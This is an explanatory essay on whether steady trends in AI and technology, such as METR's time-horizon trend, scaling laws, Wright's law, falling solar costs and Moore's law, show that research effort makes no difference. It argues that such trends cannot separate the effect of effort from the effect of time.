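# Does a steady trend in AI progress mean that research effort makes no difference?

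## What does the argument say, and what kind of trend does it rest on?

Many technologies improve at a surprisingly regular pace. The most famous example is Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and artificial intelligence (AI) now has several similar trends. Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let people compare systems with each other and across years. When researchers plot the results against the date, the points often lie close to a straight line for years.

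One much-discussed trend line comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

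It is tempting to draw a lesson from a chart like that. The line has been straight for years, whoever worked on the problem, so working on it changes nothing. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A measure of progress has followed a straight line against the date for many years.
2. Over those years the people, methods and funding behind it changed, and the line stayed straight.
3. So the line does not depend on who works on the problem, or on how hard they work.
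4. The line will continue.
5. Therefore working on the problem makes no difference to when, or whether, somebody solves it.

This argument is a reconstruction. Various people have defended parts of it in print, but most do not draw its conclusion. Joel Becker, in *Straight lines on graphs*, comes close to premises 1 and 4. He describes people who start out distrusting extrapolation, make their own guesses about AI, and then notice that the straight lines predicted the future better than their guesses did. But he also thinks it natural that progress would slow if the inputs to AI research slowed, which contradicts step 3.

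The problem is in step 3. Premise 2 covers only people replacing one another, not a period in which everybody stopped, so it can't show what the line would have done then. A straight line also doesn't mean that the amount of effort stayed the same. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) argues that, by default, we should expect constant progress in science from exponentially growing inputs. If that is right, a steady line is what we should expect when a field keeps increasing its research effort.

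Ancient philosophers discussed the same pattern of reasoning in the "lazy argument" about a sick man. If he is fated to recover, the argument goes, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that fate may have settled both the recovery and the doctor's visit that brings it about. One can accept that the man will recover and still deny that he would recover without the visit. Likewise, someone can be confident that a trend will continue because they are confident that people will keep working.

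People reach the conclusion in an optimistic or a pessimistic way. Optimists see a fast-rising trend and think the problem will be solved anyway. Pessimists see a slow or flat trend and think the problem will not be solved in time whatever we do. The pessimistic version also assumes a deadline. Its own weakness is that a flat trend looks the same whether the problem resists effort or hardly anyone has tried to solve it.

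### Three conclusions of different strength

"Effort makes no difference" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The strongest claim is that effort, meaning people, money and experiments, has no total effect. The total effect is the difference between a field's progress with all of its effort and its progress with none. Few people would accept that this difference is zero, because the METR line would then have to keep rising after every AI laboratory closed.

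A weaker claim is that research effort has no marginal effect, meaning that one more researcher adds nothing. This can be nearly true even when the total effect of research is enormous. Suppose a field's speed grows with the square root of the number of people in it. With 1,000 researchers, the next one makes the field about 0.05% faster, which brings a milestone ten years away forward by a little under two days. That change is too small to see on a chart, but it could still be worth a career, depending on the milestone.

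*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the closest published statement to "it will happen anyway", but its evidence mostly supports this weaker claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automating work, and it ends with a job advert. Their case rests on economic incentives, similar inventions in isolated civilisations, and simultaneous discovery, not on a fitted trend. As an example of simultaneous discovery, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886.

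That is good evidence that the world could have done without Hall alone or Héroult alone, but it is no evidence that the world could have done without both of them and everyone else working on the problem. Barnett and colleagues also grant that people can delay a technology, which means that choices affect when it arrives. On the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that their determinism also assumes no change in how well humanity coordinates. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but sees no reason to treat that as permanent.

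The third conclusion is that work aimed at this particular problem is wasted, because general scaling (bigger models, more data, more computing power) will solve it along the way. An anonymous researcher at one of the main industry laboratories gave an early and fairly blunt statement of a similar view in an interview with Jeff Kaufman, *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017). The researcher thought that progress in machine learning was almost entirely constrained by hardware and data, and that if the hardware and data of 2017 had existed in the mid-1950s, the field would have reached roughly the 2017 state of the art within ten to twenty years.

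The researcher concluded from this that there is little point in trying to steer the field's direction beyond the next few years. If people neglect an area, faster machines make many results there easy to get a few years later, and the area quickly catches up. The researcher was arguing against trying to speed up, relative to the rest of AI, the parts that seem likely to make it safer. On this view, that strategy would not work very well.

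The same researcher thought that effort had brought one result, in the game of Go, forward by years. Go would probably have taken nearly the expected ten years if the work had stayed in academia, the researcher said, but a company got there sooner with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, by putting far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before. Kaufman had a doubt about the catching-up story, because it depends on what fraction of the best research directions people actually pursue. If the fraction is low, a neglected area may stay neglected. The interview is a second-hand report of one person's opinion from 2017, but it is useful because it treats timing and direction separately.

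Some close observers of the field dispute the third conclusion. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* holds that "AI researchers solve domains when we focus on them, not really by accident", and that progress only sometimes generalises to other domains. Becker offers a rough compromise. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge and fairly unselected body of text, improves it across the board, while post-training improves it on the kinds of problem a company chooses to pay for. On this view, progress on any given problem depends partly on scaling and partly on people choosing to target it.

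Waiting for the trend is sometimes the right choice. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a tongue-in-cheek 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, gives an example from astronomy. It assumes that the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. Any calculation that would take more than about 26 months on today's computer then finishes sooner if the astronomer waits and buys a better one later. For a 41.2-month calculation, the best plan is to wait a year, and the work still finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. The mathematics is correct, and the plan works because astronomers don't make the chips, so their waiting doesn't affect the trend. If the chip designers also took the year off, there would be no better computer to buy.

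### Time trends and scaling laws

Discussions of "the trend" in AI often run together two different kinds of chart.

A time trend is a regular relation between a measure of performance and the calendar date. METR's is one. If $H_0$ is the time horizon at the start and $d$ is the doubling time, the horizon after a time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

This trend is a straight line on a chart with an ordinary date axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up is a doubling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, gives a deliberately naive extrapolation. OpenAI's model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month of work is about eight doublings away, which at 218 days per doubling takes about 4.8 years from o1's release. The only input to this calculation is time, not computing power, money or researchers,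 though the same paper lists limits on compute, investment in algorithms and the automation of AI research as things that could change the slope. Becker notes that the line appears to steepen around 2024, so it may not be quite straight even in the recent past.

A scaling law has no date in it. It is a fitted relation between a model's performance and its inputs: compute (the amount of calculation spent on training), data, or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, with $k$ for the constant,

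$$L(C) = L_\infty + k\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

$C$ is the input, say compute. $L_\infty$ is a floor, the loss that would remain however large $C$ became. The rest is the excess loss, which shrinks as a power of $C$. Subtract the floor and take logarithms of both sides:

$$\log(L - L_\infty) = \log k - \alpha \log C.$$

That equation gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The constant $k$ sets the line's height, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), researchers who don't subtract the floor can easily underestimate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

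Exponents for language models tend to be small, so even large increases in compute reduce the excess loss only slightly. With $\alpha = 0.05$, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about a million times the compute. With $\alpha = 0.1$, halving it takes about a thousand times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes a similar point about the well-known log-log plots that OpenAI published in 2020, whose neat lines show steady improvement but whose small exponents mean poor returns on the resources spent. Because the exponents are small, a modest cut in the constant $k$ can match a large increase in compute. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a researcher who cuts $k$ by a tenth reduces the excess loss as much as an eightfold increase in compute would.

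A scaling law is specific to a recipe, meaning everything researchers hold fixed while they measure the law: the architecture, the mix of data, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and the rest of the training method. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), scaling behaviour depends even on details as small as batch size and the order of the data. Theorists disagree about how much a new recipe can change. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, but that the constants can be improved. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) got different exponents from different optimisers, though only in controlled regression experiments far from the scale of a language model.

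### Why neither chart answers the causal question

To tell whether research effort matters, we need to know what would have happened with a different amount of it. A trend over time cannot show this, because effort changed along with time throughout the trend. A scaling law cannot show it either, because researchers keep the training recipe fixed when they measure one, and changing that recipe is a large part of their work.

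Whitfill and colleagues examined the time horizon both ways, which makes the gap easy to see. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. It follows that

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\,(g_{\text{compute}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}),$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate and $\gamma$ is the return on compute when the algorithms do not change. METR's time trend gives the left-hand side and nothing else. To check that $\gamma$ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. One common slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after a correction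 for how efficiently each model's developers had divided the compute between size and data. Because the evidence comes from only two families of models, and the line levelled off somewhat at the top, Whitfill and colleagues do not call the result decisive.

Research effort enters the model mostly through $g_{\text{algorithms}}$, which even a perfect measurement of $\gamma$ would leave unexplained. The main version of the model assumes that better algorithms come only from compute spent on experiments. The growth of the horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. An appendix adds human researchers as a second input. If the number of researchers and the amount of compute grow at similar rates, the two versions predict the same straight line. Their predictions differ only if one input slows and the other does not, for instance if laboratories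 stopped hiring but kept buying chips. So a record in which both inputs grew together cannot be used to tell whether extra researchers matter.

Economists faced this problem long before AI. For many products, unit cost falls as cumulative production rises, and governments have used that pattern to justify subsidies. But production usually grows exponentially, so the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost linearly with time. Regressions therefore can't reliably separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time.

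Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production during the Second World War to separate the effect of production experience from that of time. Battlefield needs pushed output up abruptly and then let it drop, so production did not simply follow a steady trend over time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production drastically by the following spring, while the labour needed per car kept falling more or less throughout. Using 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost data for more than 500 products and a set of price indices, Lafond and colleagues attributed the fall in costs about equally to production experience and to a time trend, with large differences between products. The share they assign to time also depended on effort, because it includes whatever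 reached a product from outside its own production line, such as knowledge that people in other industries had to produce.

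## How can progress be steady if it depends on effort?

Wartime production rose and then fell, but production in most industries keeps growing at a fairly constant rate. Such smooth growth is one of several ways people's work can produce a steady trend.

### Effort that grows at a steady rate

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building a given aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is called the learning curve, or Wright's law. With $c$ for the cost of one unit and $Z$ for cumulative production, meaning everything made so far,

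$$c = B\,Z^{-w}.$$

The constant $B$ sets the starting level and the exponent $w$ sets how fast cost falls. An exponent of 0.32 gives Wright's 20%, because $2^{-0.32}$ is about 0.8. Savings of this size occur in very different industries. *From Sputnik to Starship* estimates that the cost of launching a kilogram into space fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the cumulative payload launched, or about 21% per doubling.

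Economists often treat cumulative production as a rough stand-in for effort, since the more people make of something, the more chances they have had to improve it. The date does not appear in the formula at all. But in 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that one extra assumption turns the learning curve into a time trend. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate $g$, so that $Z = Z_0 e^{gt}$. Substituting this into the learning curve gives

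$$c = B\,Z_0^{-w}\,e^{-wgt}.$$

Cost now falls exponentially with the date, at a rate $m = wg$. Researchers call this a generalised form of Moore's law. Production is still the only cause of the decline in the model, although a chart of cost against date makes it look as though time is the cause.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Sahal's idea in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. If Sahal was right, the directly measured exponent $w$ should equal $m/g$, the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which production grows. The two numbers matched closely across the technologies.

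Nagy and colleagues then tested the laws by forecasting costs from earlier dates, using only the data up to each date. Wright's law, which is based on production, did only slightly better than Moore's law, which uses only the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. So a time trend that forecasts well is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because a model built on effort would have forecast about as well.

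An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative effort, which starts at one unit and doubles every two years. Cost then falls 20% every two years, which is a perfectly steady trend over time. By year 10, cumulative effort has reached 32 units and is growing by about 11 a year. Funders then freeze yearly effort at that level, so the field stops growing but doesn't shrink.

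Over the next ten years the field adds about 111 units of effort, bringing the total to 143, roughly 4.5 times the year-10 figure. Cost falls to $4.5^{-0.32}$, or about 62%, of its year-10 value. If effort had kept growing, cumulative effort would have doubled five more times and cost would have fallen to 33%. If everybody had stopped, cost would have stayed at 100%. These three histories are identical up to year 10, so an observer could not tell from the first ten years of data which one was coming.

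The effect of the freeze would be hard to see at first. After one year, cost would be at 91% of its year-10 value, compared with 89% on the old trend. But at constant effort, each 20% fall in cost takes twice as long as the one before: 2.9 years, then 5.8, then 11.5. The field would need about 89 years to make the progress it would have made in ten with growing effort.

In this model, progress slows if effort stays constant, so a steady trend requires effort to keep growing, as the number of researchers working on chips did.

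### Many small contributions

A trend can also be smooth because no single contribution to it is very large. Suppose a field makes $N$ independent improvements a year, each adding $\mu$ to the logarithm of performance on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The year's total is $N\mu$ on average, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. Relative to the total, the variation is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{N}}.$$

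If the standard deviation $\sigma$ of an improvement's size equals the mean $\mu$, a field with four improvements a year typically swings 50% around its average pace, while a field with 400 swings 5%. In the larger field, projects fail and people leave but the total hardly changes, so a trend can continue even after everyone behind it has been replaced. But a funding cut that hits every project in the same year doesn't average out.

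Solar panels are a real example. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied why the cost of making a solar module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They expressed the cost as an equation in physical and economic quantities, such as the module's efficiency and the price of silicon, and calculated how much of the fall came from changes in each.

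No cause accounted for as much as a quarter of the total. Higher efficiency contributed 23%, cheaper materials other than silicon 21%, a lower silicon price 16% and using less silicon 14%. Larger wafers (the thin silicon slices that become cells) and larger factories contributed 11% each, and fewer faulty products 7%. A leftover term slightly raised costs. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this even spread may help explain why the decline was relatively steady.

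Their equation also shows how hard it can be to see one factor's contribution in a smooth trend. Cost per watt is inversely proportional to efficiency, which rose from 8% in 1980 to 15.2% in 2012. If efficiency had stayed at 8% and everything else had gone as it did, a module in 2012 would have cost about $2.05 per watt. The cost would have fallen 14-fold instead of 27-fold, which would still have looked impressive on a chart, even though each watt would have cost nearly twice as much as it actually did.

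### Methods that replace one another

A single method typically improves slowly while people work out how to use it, then quickly, and then slowly again as it nears its limits. Its performance plotted against time forms an S-curve. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reviews earlier work that applied such curves to chips and other technologies, and suggests that both physical limits and economic forces may cause the curves to flatten.

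A series of S-curves can add up to something close to an exponential. Imagine a field where every method eventually improves performance tenfold, and where a new method reaches the halfway point of its gain every five years. Performance $P$ could then follow

$$\log_{10} P(t) = \sum_k \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-5k)}},$$

where $t$ is in years and $k$ numbers the methods. Each method takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, so one is still levelling off while the next is picking up. Total performance grows tenfold every five years and never strays more than about 12% from a perfectly steady exponential. If each method delivered its whole gain in a month, the same sum would look like a staircase.

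Suppose that nobody invents a successor to the latest method. When that method is halfway through its gain, the chart looks almost exactly as it would if a successor were on the way, so it is hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential. But only about a threefold improvement is left before progress stops, and the old trend would have delivered that much in two and a half years.

The sum shows how uneven work can produce a steady line, but it doesn't explain why each new method has arrived in time, or guarantee that the next one will. Usually somebody has to notice that gains from the current method are slowing, or guess that they soon will, and fund work on alternatives that are still worse. The well-known trends may also make timely successors look more reliable than they are, because a technology becomes famous for a long straight trend only if its successors arrived in time.

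### Effort that moves to the bottleneck

Successors turn up partly because people look for them where they are most needed. A product has several parts, and often one of them limits the whole product. Improving that part helps the product most, so engineers and money move to it. Once it improves, another part becomes the main obstacle and the work moves there. Progress on each part comes in bursts, but total progress is smoother because people don't keep working on parts where there is little left to gain.

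The solar figures fit this pattern. Kavlak and colleagues divided the cost of a module into silicon, other materials, and costs that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour and electricity. In 1980 silicon was the largest cost, at $10.88 of the $29.07 per watt. By 2001 the silicon cost had fallen by 95%, more than either of the others, and factory-dependent costs made up 57% of the total. Over the next eleven years those costs fell the most, by 84%, as the typical factory's annual output grew from about 13 megawatts of modules to 1,000. By 2012 other materials, such as glass and metal pastes, made up about half of the remaining cost.

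In both periods, then, the largest cost fell fastest. Two periods are not much evidence, and deliberate effort by the solar industry doesn't fully explain the falling costs. Solar manufacturers also benefited from the chip industry, since until the mid-2000s they mostly used silicon that chipmakers had rejected.

That supply ran short around 2006, when the solar industry's demand for silicon overtook the chip industry's, and prices surged. Silicon producers responded by adding capacity. By 2012 the price was $26 a kilogram, compared with $36 in 2001.

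This mechanism gives some support to the weaker claim that one more researcher adds little. If a group stops working on a bottleneck, other people have a stronger reason to work on it, so the field loses less than the group would have contributed. But this works only if other people have the skills and money to step in, and it can't make up for everyone cutting their effort at once.

### When effort and time rise together

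These mechanisms all leave the same difficulty for anyone looking at the historical record. Suppose cost really depends on both cumulative effort and the date:

$$c = c_0\,Z^{-b}\,e^{-at}.$$

Here $b$ measures the effect of effort, and $a$ measures everything that would have happened anyway. If cumulative effort grows at a steady rate $g$, the logarithm of cost falls at the rate

$$a + bg.$$

We can estimate this sum from the data, but not the size of each part. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More years of the same data don't help, because each year adds another point to the same line.

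In the invented example above, the sum is about 0.11 per year. One could credit all of it to effort, all of it to time, or half to each, and all three versions would fit the first ten years perfectly. They give very different answers about the next ten:

| What drives the fall in cost | Effort keeps growing | Yearly effort frozen | Effort stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort alone | 33% | 62% | 100% |
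| Half effort, half time | 33% | 45% | 57% |
| Time alone | 33% | 33% | 33% |

*Cost at year 20 as a share of cost at year 10.*

As the first column shows, every version gives the same correct answer as long as effort keeps growing. Forecasts can therefore succeed without settling whether effort makes a difference.

Nagy and colleagues had this problem with real data. They also tried a formula that included both production and time, but dropped it because it fitted the past well and forecast badly. They concluded that separating the effects of production and time would require enough technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, which their collection lacked.

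People can also give effort too much credit. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus criticised the use of learning curves in climate and energy models. Suppose a product gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to how much of it people make. Buyers respond by buying more, so cumulative production rises as cost falls. The chart shows a learning curve, even though the falling cost caused the extra production.

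Lafond and colleagues set out his model in a form that makes the size of the error easy to calculate. Let $\epsilon$ be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and let $d$ be the rate at which demand would grow at constant prices. Someone who fits a learning curve to the data hopes to recover the exponent $b$. What they get is

$$\frac{a + bd}{a\epsilon + d}.$$

Suppose $b = 0$, so that producers learn nothing from making the product. Suppose also that outside causes cut its cost by 4% a year, demand grows by 8% a year at constant prices, and each 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. The formula then gives an exponent of 4/12, or a third. An analyst would report that cost falls 21% with each doubling of production, almost exactly Wright's figure, even though production has no effect on cost.

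The model makes sense only if $b\epsilon$ is below 1, and in that case any positive $a$ makes the estimate too high. A government that relied on the estimate would expect too much from a subsidy. The obvious remedy is to add a time trend to the regression, but in Nordhaus's data this often changed the estimated exponents more than tenfold, as one would expect when the data can't separate the two causes.

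Analysts can also make the opposite error and mistake the effect of effort for an effect of time. In research on renewable energy that Lafond and colleagues review, the time trend tended to absorb the effect of research and development (R&D) because R&D also grew over time.

### Attempts to separate them

The wartime data at least partly avoid both problems, because production did not simply rise with time and lower costs were not the main reason for larger orders. A review board said in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

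Lafond and colleagues compared monthly changes in the logarithm of cost with monthly changes in the logarithm of cumulative production. Any fall that continued regardless of changes in production counted towards time. For their set of 523 products they had only an early and a late cost for each, so there they compared products with one another. The results differ quite a lot between the three sets of data:

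| Data | Average fall per month | Share due to time | Remainder, due to production experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Price indices for military contracts | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

The overall result is close to the half-and-half row in the earlier table. The estimates also show how large Nordhaus's error is in practice. Allowing for a time trend lowers the estimated saving per doubling of production from 16% to 14% in the labour data, and from 6.6% to 3.7% in the unit costs. For unit costs, a learning curve without a time trend would therefore have overstated the effect of experience by almost a factor of two.

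The result from the labour data is the most robust of the three. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, they no longer found an effect of experience on contract prices, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out the original result. The same change made no difference to the result for labour. They also had to estimate how much of each product factories had made before the war. Under other plausible estimates, time often accounted for a larger share of the improvement, but never more than about 70%.

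Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly R&D figures for individual products, although military research grew very fast during the war. If that research lowered costs, the estimated time trend and the estimated effect of experience probably each include part of its effect. The study is therefore better evidence on whether larger orders cut costs than on whether research does.

In the solar study, Kavlak and colleagues used an equation that gave the effect of each physical change in the product on its cost, so they did not need to correlate cost with production. They then classified each change by the kind of work that produced it. Changes that required a laboratory or an experimental production line counted as R&D, and those that came from repeating routine manufacturing counted as learning-by-doing. Savings from bigger factories or bulk purchases counted as economies of scale.

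On this accounting, public and private R&D produced 59% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, economies of scale 22% and learning-by-doing only 7%. Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon, which the solar industry owed largely to chipmakers. The famous learning curve for solar modules shows cost falling about 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Since so little of that fall came from learning-by-doing, cumulative capacity was mostly a proxy for other things that grew with it.

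Kavlak and colleagues attribute none of the fall to the passage of time itself. They estimate that at most about 23% came from developments outside the solar industry, which were the work of people in other industries. They also estimate that policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, account for about 60% of the fall. That figure assumes that companies did half of the effective R&D and did it because of the market those policies created. If private R&D had achieved nothing, the policies would still account for roughly a third, through larger factories and manufacturing experience.

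Sorting the causes this way takes judgement. The 59% for R&D is the sum of the gains from efficiency, wafer size and silicon use, plus half of the gains from other materials. Giving factory workers more credit for the thinner wafers would lower the figure for R&D and raise the one for learning-by-doing. Kavlak and colleagues tried several other ways of assigning the causes, and R&D stayed important in all of them.

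Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that their method overlooks a "butterfly effect" of people and events that happened to come together, without which solar modules would probably still be expensive. If he is right, the even spread of causes is misleading, because a few early events may have made many of the later improvements possible. The cost equation can't settle this, because it can show how much thinner wafers saved but not whether anyone would have made them if a few people had done something else.

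## What kept Moore's law going?

Moore's law is a good test of the claim that research effort makes no difference, because the obstacles chipmakers faced are well documented and economists have estimated how much research it took to overcome them.

### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore's original forecast was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the chip's cost over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. So at any given time, a certain number of components per chip makes each component cheapest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and observed that it was roughly doubling every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He thought this would take work, and wrote of the problem of getting more working chips out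 of each wafer that "only the engineering effort is needed".

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the roughly 65,000-fold rise in components per chip since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. That left a factor of about 100 for what he called cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he forecast that by the end of the decade the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two.

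Growth did slow, as Moore had predicted, but Mollick (2006), who studied the law's history, found that Moore was partly lucky. Moore was counting on a new, very dense kind of memory chip, which failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Growth therefore slowed almost at once instead of over several years.

Moore's law describes a real trend, but a less steady one than its reputation suggests. Mollick argues that it is a series of different laws, and that people revised it whenever the industry changed. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because the products of those years fell short of what factories could make, and popular articles reprinted the chart without explaining the gap. Later writers applied the law to processor speed and to memory chips, whose density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Nobody Mollick asked could trace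 the popular figure of 18 months to its source.

It also helps to distinguish four measures: transistor density (transistors per square millimetre), clock speed (cycles a processor runs per second), cost per transistor, and price-performance (the amount of computation a dollar buys). Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which combines a count with a cost. All four measures improved together for about thirty years, so it rarely mattered which one people meant until the mid-2000s.

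### Three obstacles

A transistor is a switch. The voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a strip of silicon called the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel.

For decades engineers made that layer from silicon dioxide and thinned it with each generation, because a thinner layer gives the gate more control over the channel. By the early 2000s it was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it. The gate's control depends on $\kappa/t$, where $t$ is the layer's thickness and $\kappa$ is a property of the material. Silicon dioxide has a $\kappa$ of 3.9 and hafnium oxide about 20, so a hafnium oxide layer can be about five times as thick and work equally well. The added thickness reduces tunnelling, which falls roughly exponentially as the layer gets thicker. These "high-k" materials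 worked badly with the silicon gates of the time, so engineers also had to find suitable metals for the gate. Intel began selling chips with both changes in 2007 and reported that leakage through the gate had fallen more than tenfold.

The next problem was the channel. In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel and controls it from one side only. As the channel gets shorter, current starts to leak through the silicon further down, where the gate's control is weak, so the transistor never turns fully off. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Researchers at Hitachi built an early version in 1989, and a Berkeley group with US military research funding developed it further in the late 1990s. Intel put it into mass production around 2012. Chipmakers are now moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the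 channel completely. Samsung started making them in 2022, and Intel and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, followed in 2025.

The third obstacle was light. Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and the finest repeating pattern they can print in one exposure has a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of

$$k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $\mathrm{NA}$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k_1$ can't go below 0.25. With 193-nanometre light and the best lenses, which have an $\mathrm{NA}$ of 1.35, the limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres even with an $\mathrm{NA}$ of 0.33.

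Extreme ultraviolet light was very hard to use. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machines need a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Hiroo Kinoshita and colleagues in Japan produced early images with this light in the mid-1980s. A consortium led by Intel began funding American government laboratories to work on it in 1997, and the Dutch company ASML shipped prototype machines in 2006. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung committed €1.38 billion to ASML's research and also bought shares in the company. Mass production began only around 2019.

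In all three cases, people had worked on the replacement for years before the old method reached its limit. Extreme ultraviolet light still arrived many years late, but density kept rising because chipmakers learned to print one dense pattern in several passes with the old light.

### Roadmaps and targets

From the early 1990s the American chip industry published a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. It listed what factories would need to achieve over roughly the next fifteen years, such as line widths and insulator thicknesses, with a date for each. The international editions colour-coded the entries, with red for those that nobody yet knew how to manufacture. Engineers called the red part of the table the "red brick wall", and it usually began a few years ahead.

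For the companies involved, the roadmap was closer to a list of jobs with deadlines than to a forecast. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software at the same time, and no supplier wants to be ready three years before the others.

This is one reason why the Computer History Museum's *1965* describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick adds that competition also kept it going, because companies that missed the pace lost money. In memory chips, whoever reached the market first could raise production and cut prices before rivals arrived. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government ran a joint research programme with five electronics companies and paid about a quarter of a billion dollars, or 40% of its cost. The Japanese companies then brought out the next generation of memory, the 64K chip, almost two years before most American companies did. The Americans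 had run into delays after trying to get ahead by using techniques meant for the generation after that.

Mollick argues that before there was foreign competition, those delays would have pushed back the whole generation of chips and slowed the trend. This is a fairly direct claim that effort, in this case subsidised Japanese effort, kept the trend on schedule. It also gives a reason why the trend was smooth, since companies lost out in the market when they fell behind the expected pace and sometimes when they tried to beat it.

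### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known measurement of the effort behind Moore's law. It found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

They measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of density, about 35% a year if density doubles every two years, by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so it also counts money spent on equipment. Growth stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year.

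The size of the figure depends on whose research is counted. In a draft of the same paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) gave a 75-fold rise in research effort and a fall in productivity of about 10% a year. Both versions found that effort rose and productivity fell. The blog Nintil also points out that the estimate covers only the semiconductor industry, so growing numbers of poorly paid junior researchers at universities can't explain the result.

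Some people think the result is unsurprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, and asks why anyone would expect the latest doubling, from 32 million times the original density to 64 million, to be as easy as the first. At a conference that Slate Star Codex describes, Michael Webb, one of the paper's four authors, argued that it makes sense to compare percentage growth with the number of researchers, because a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller helps by the same percentage whether a chip has a hundred of them or a million.

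### Did the extra researchers matter?

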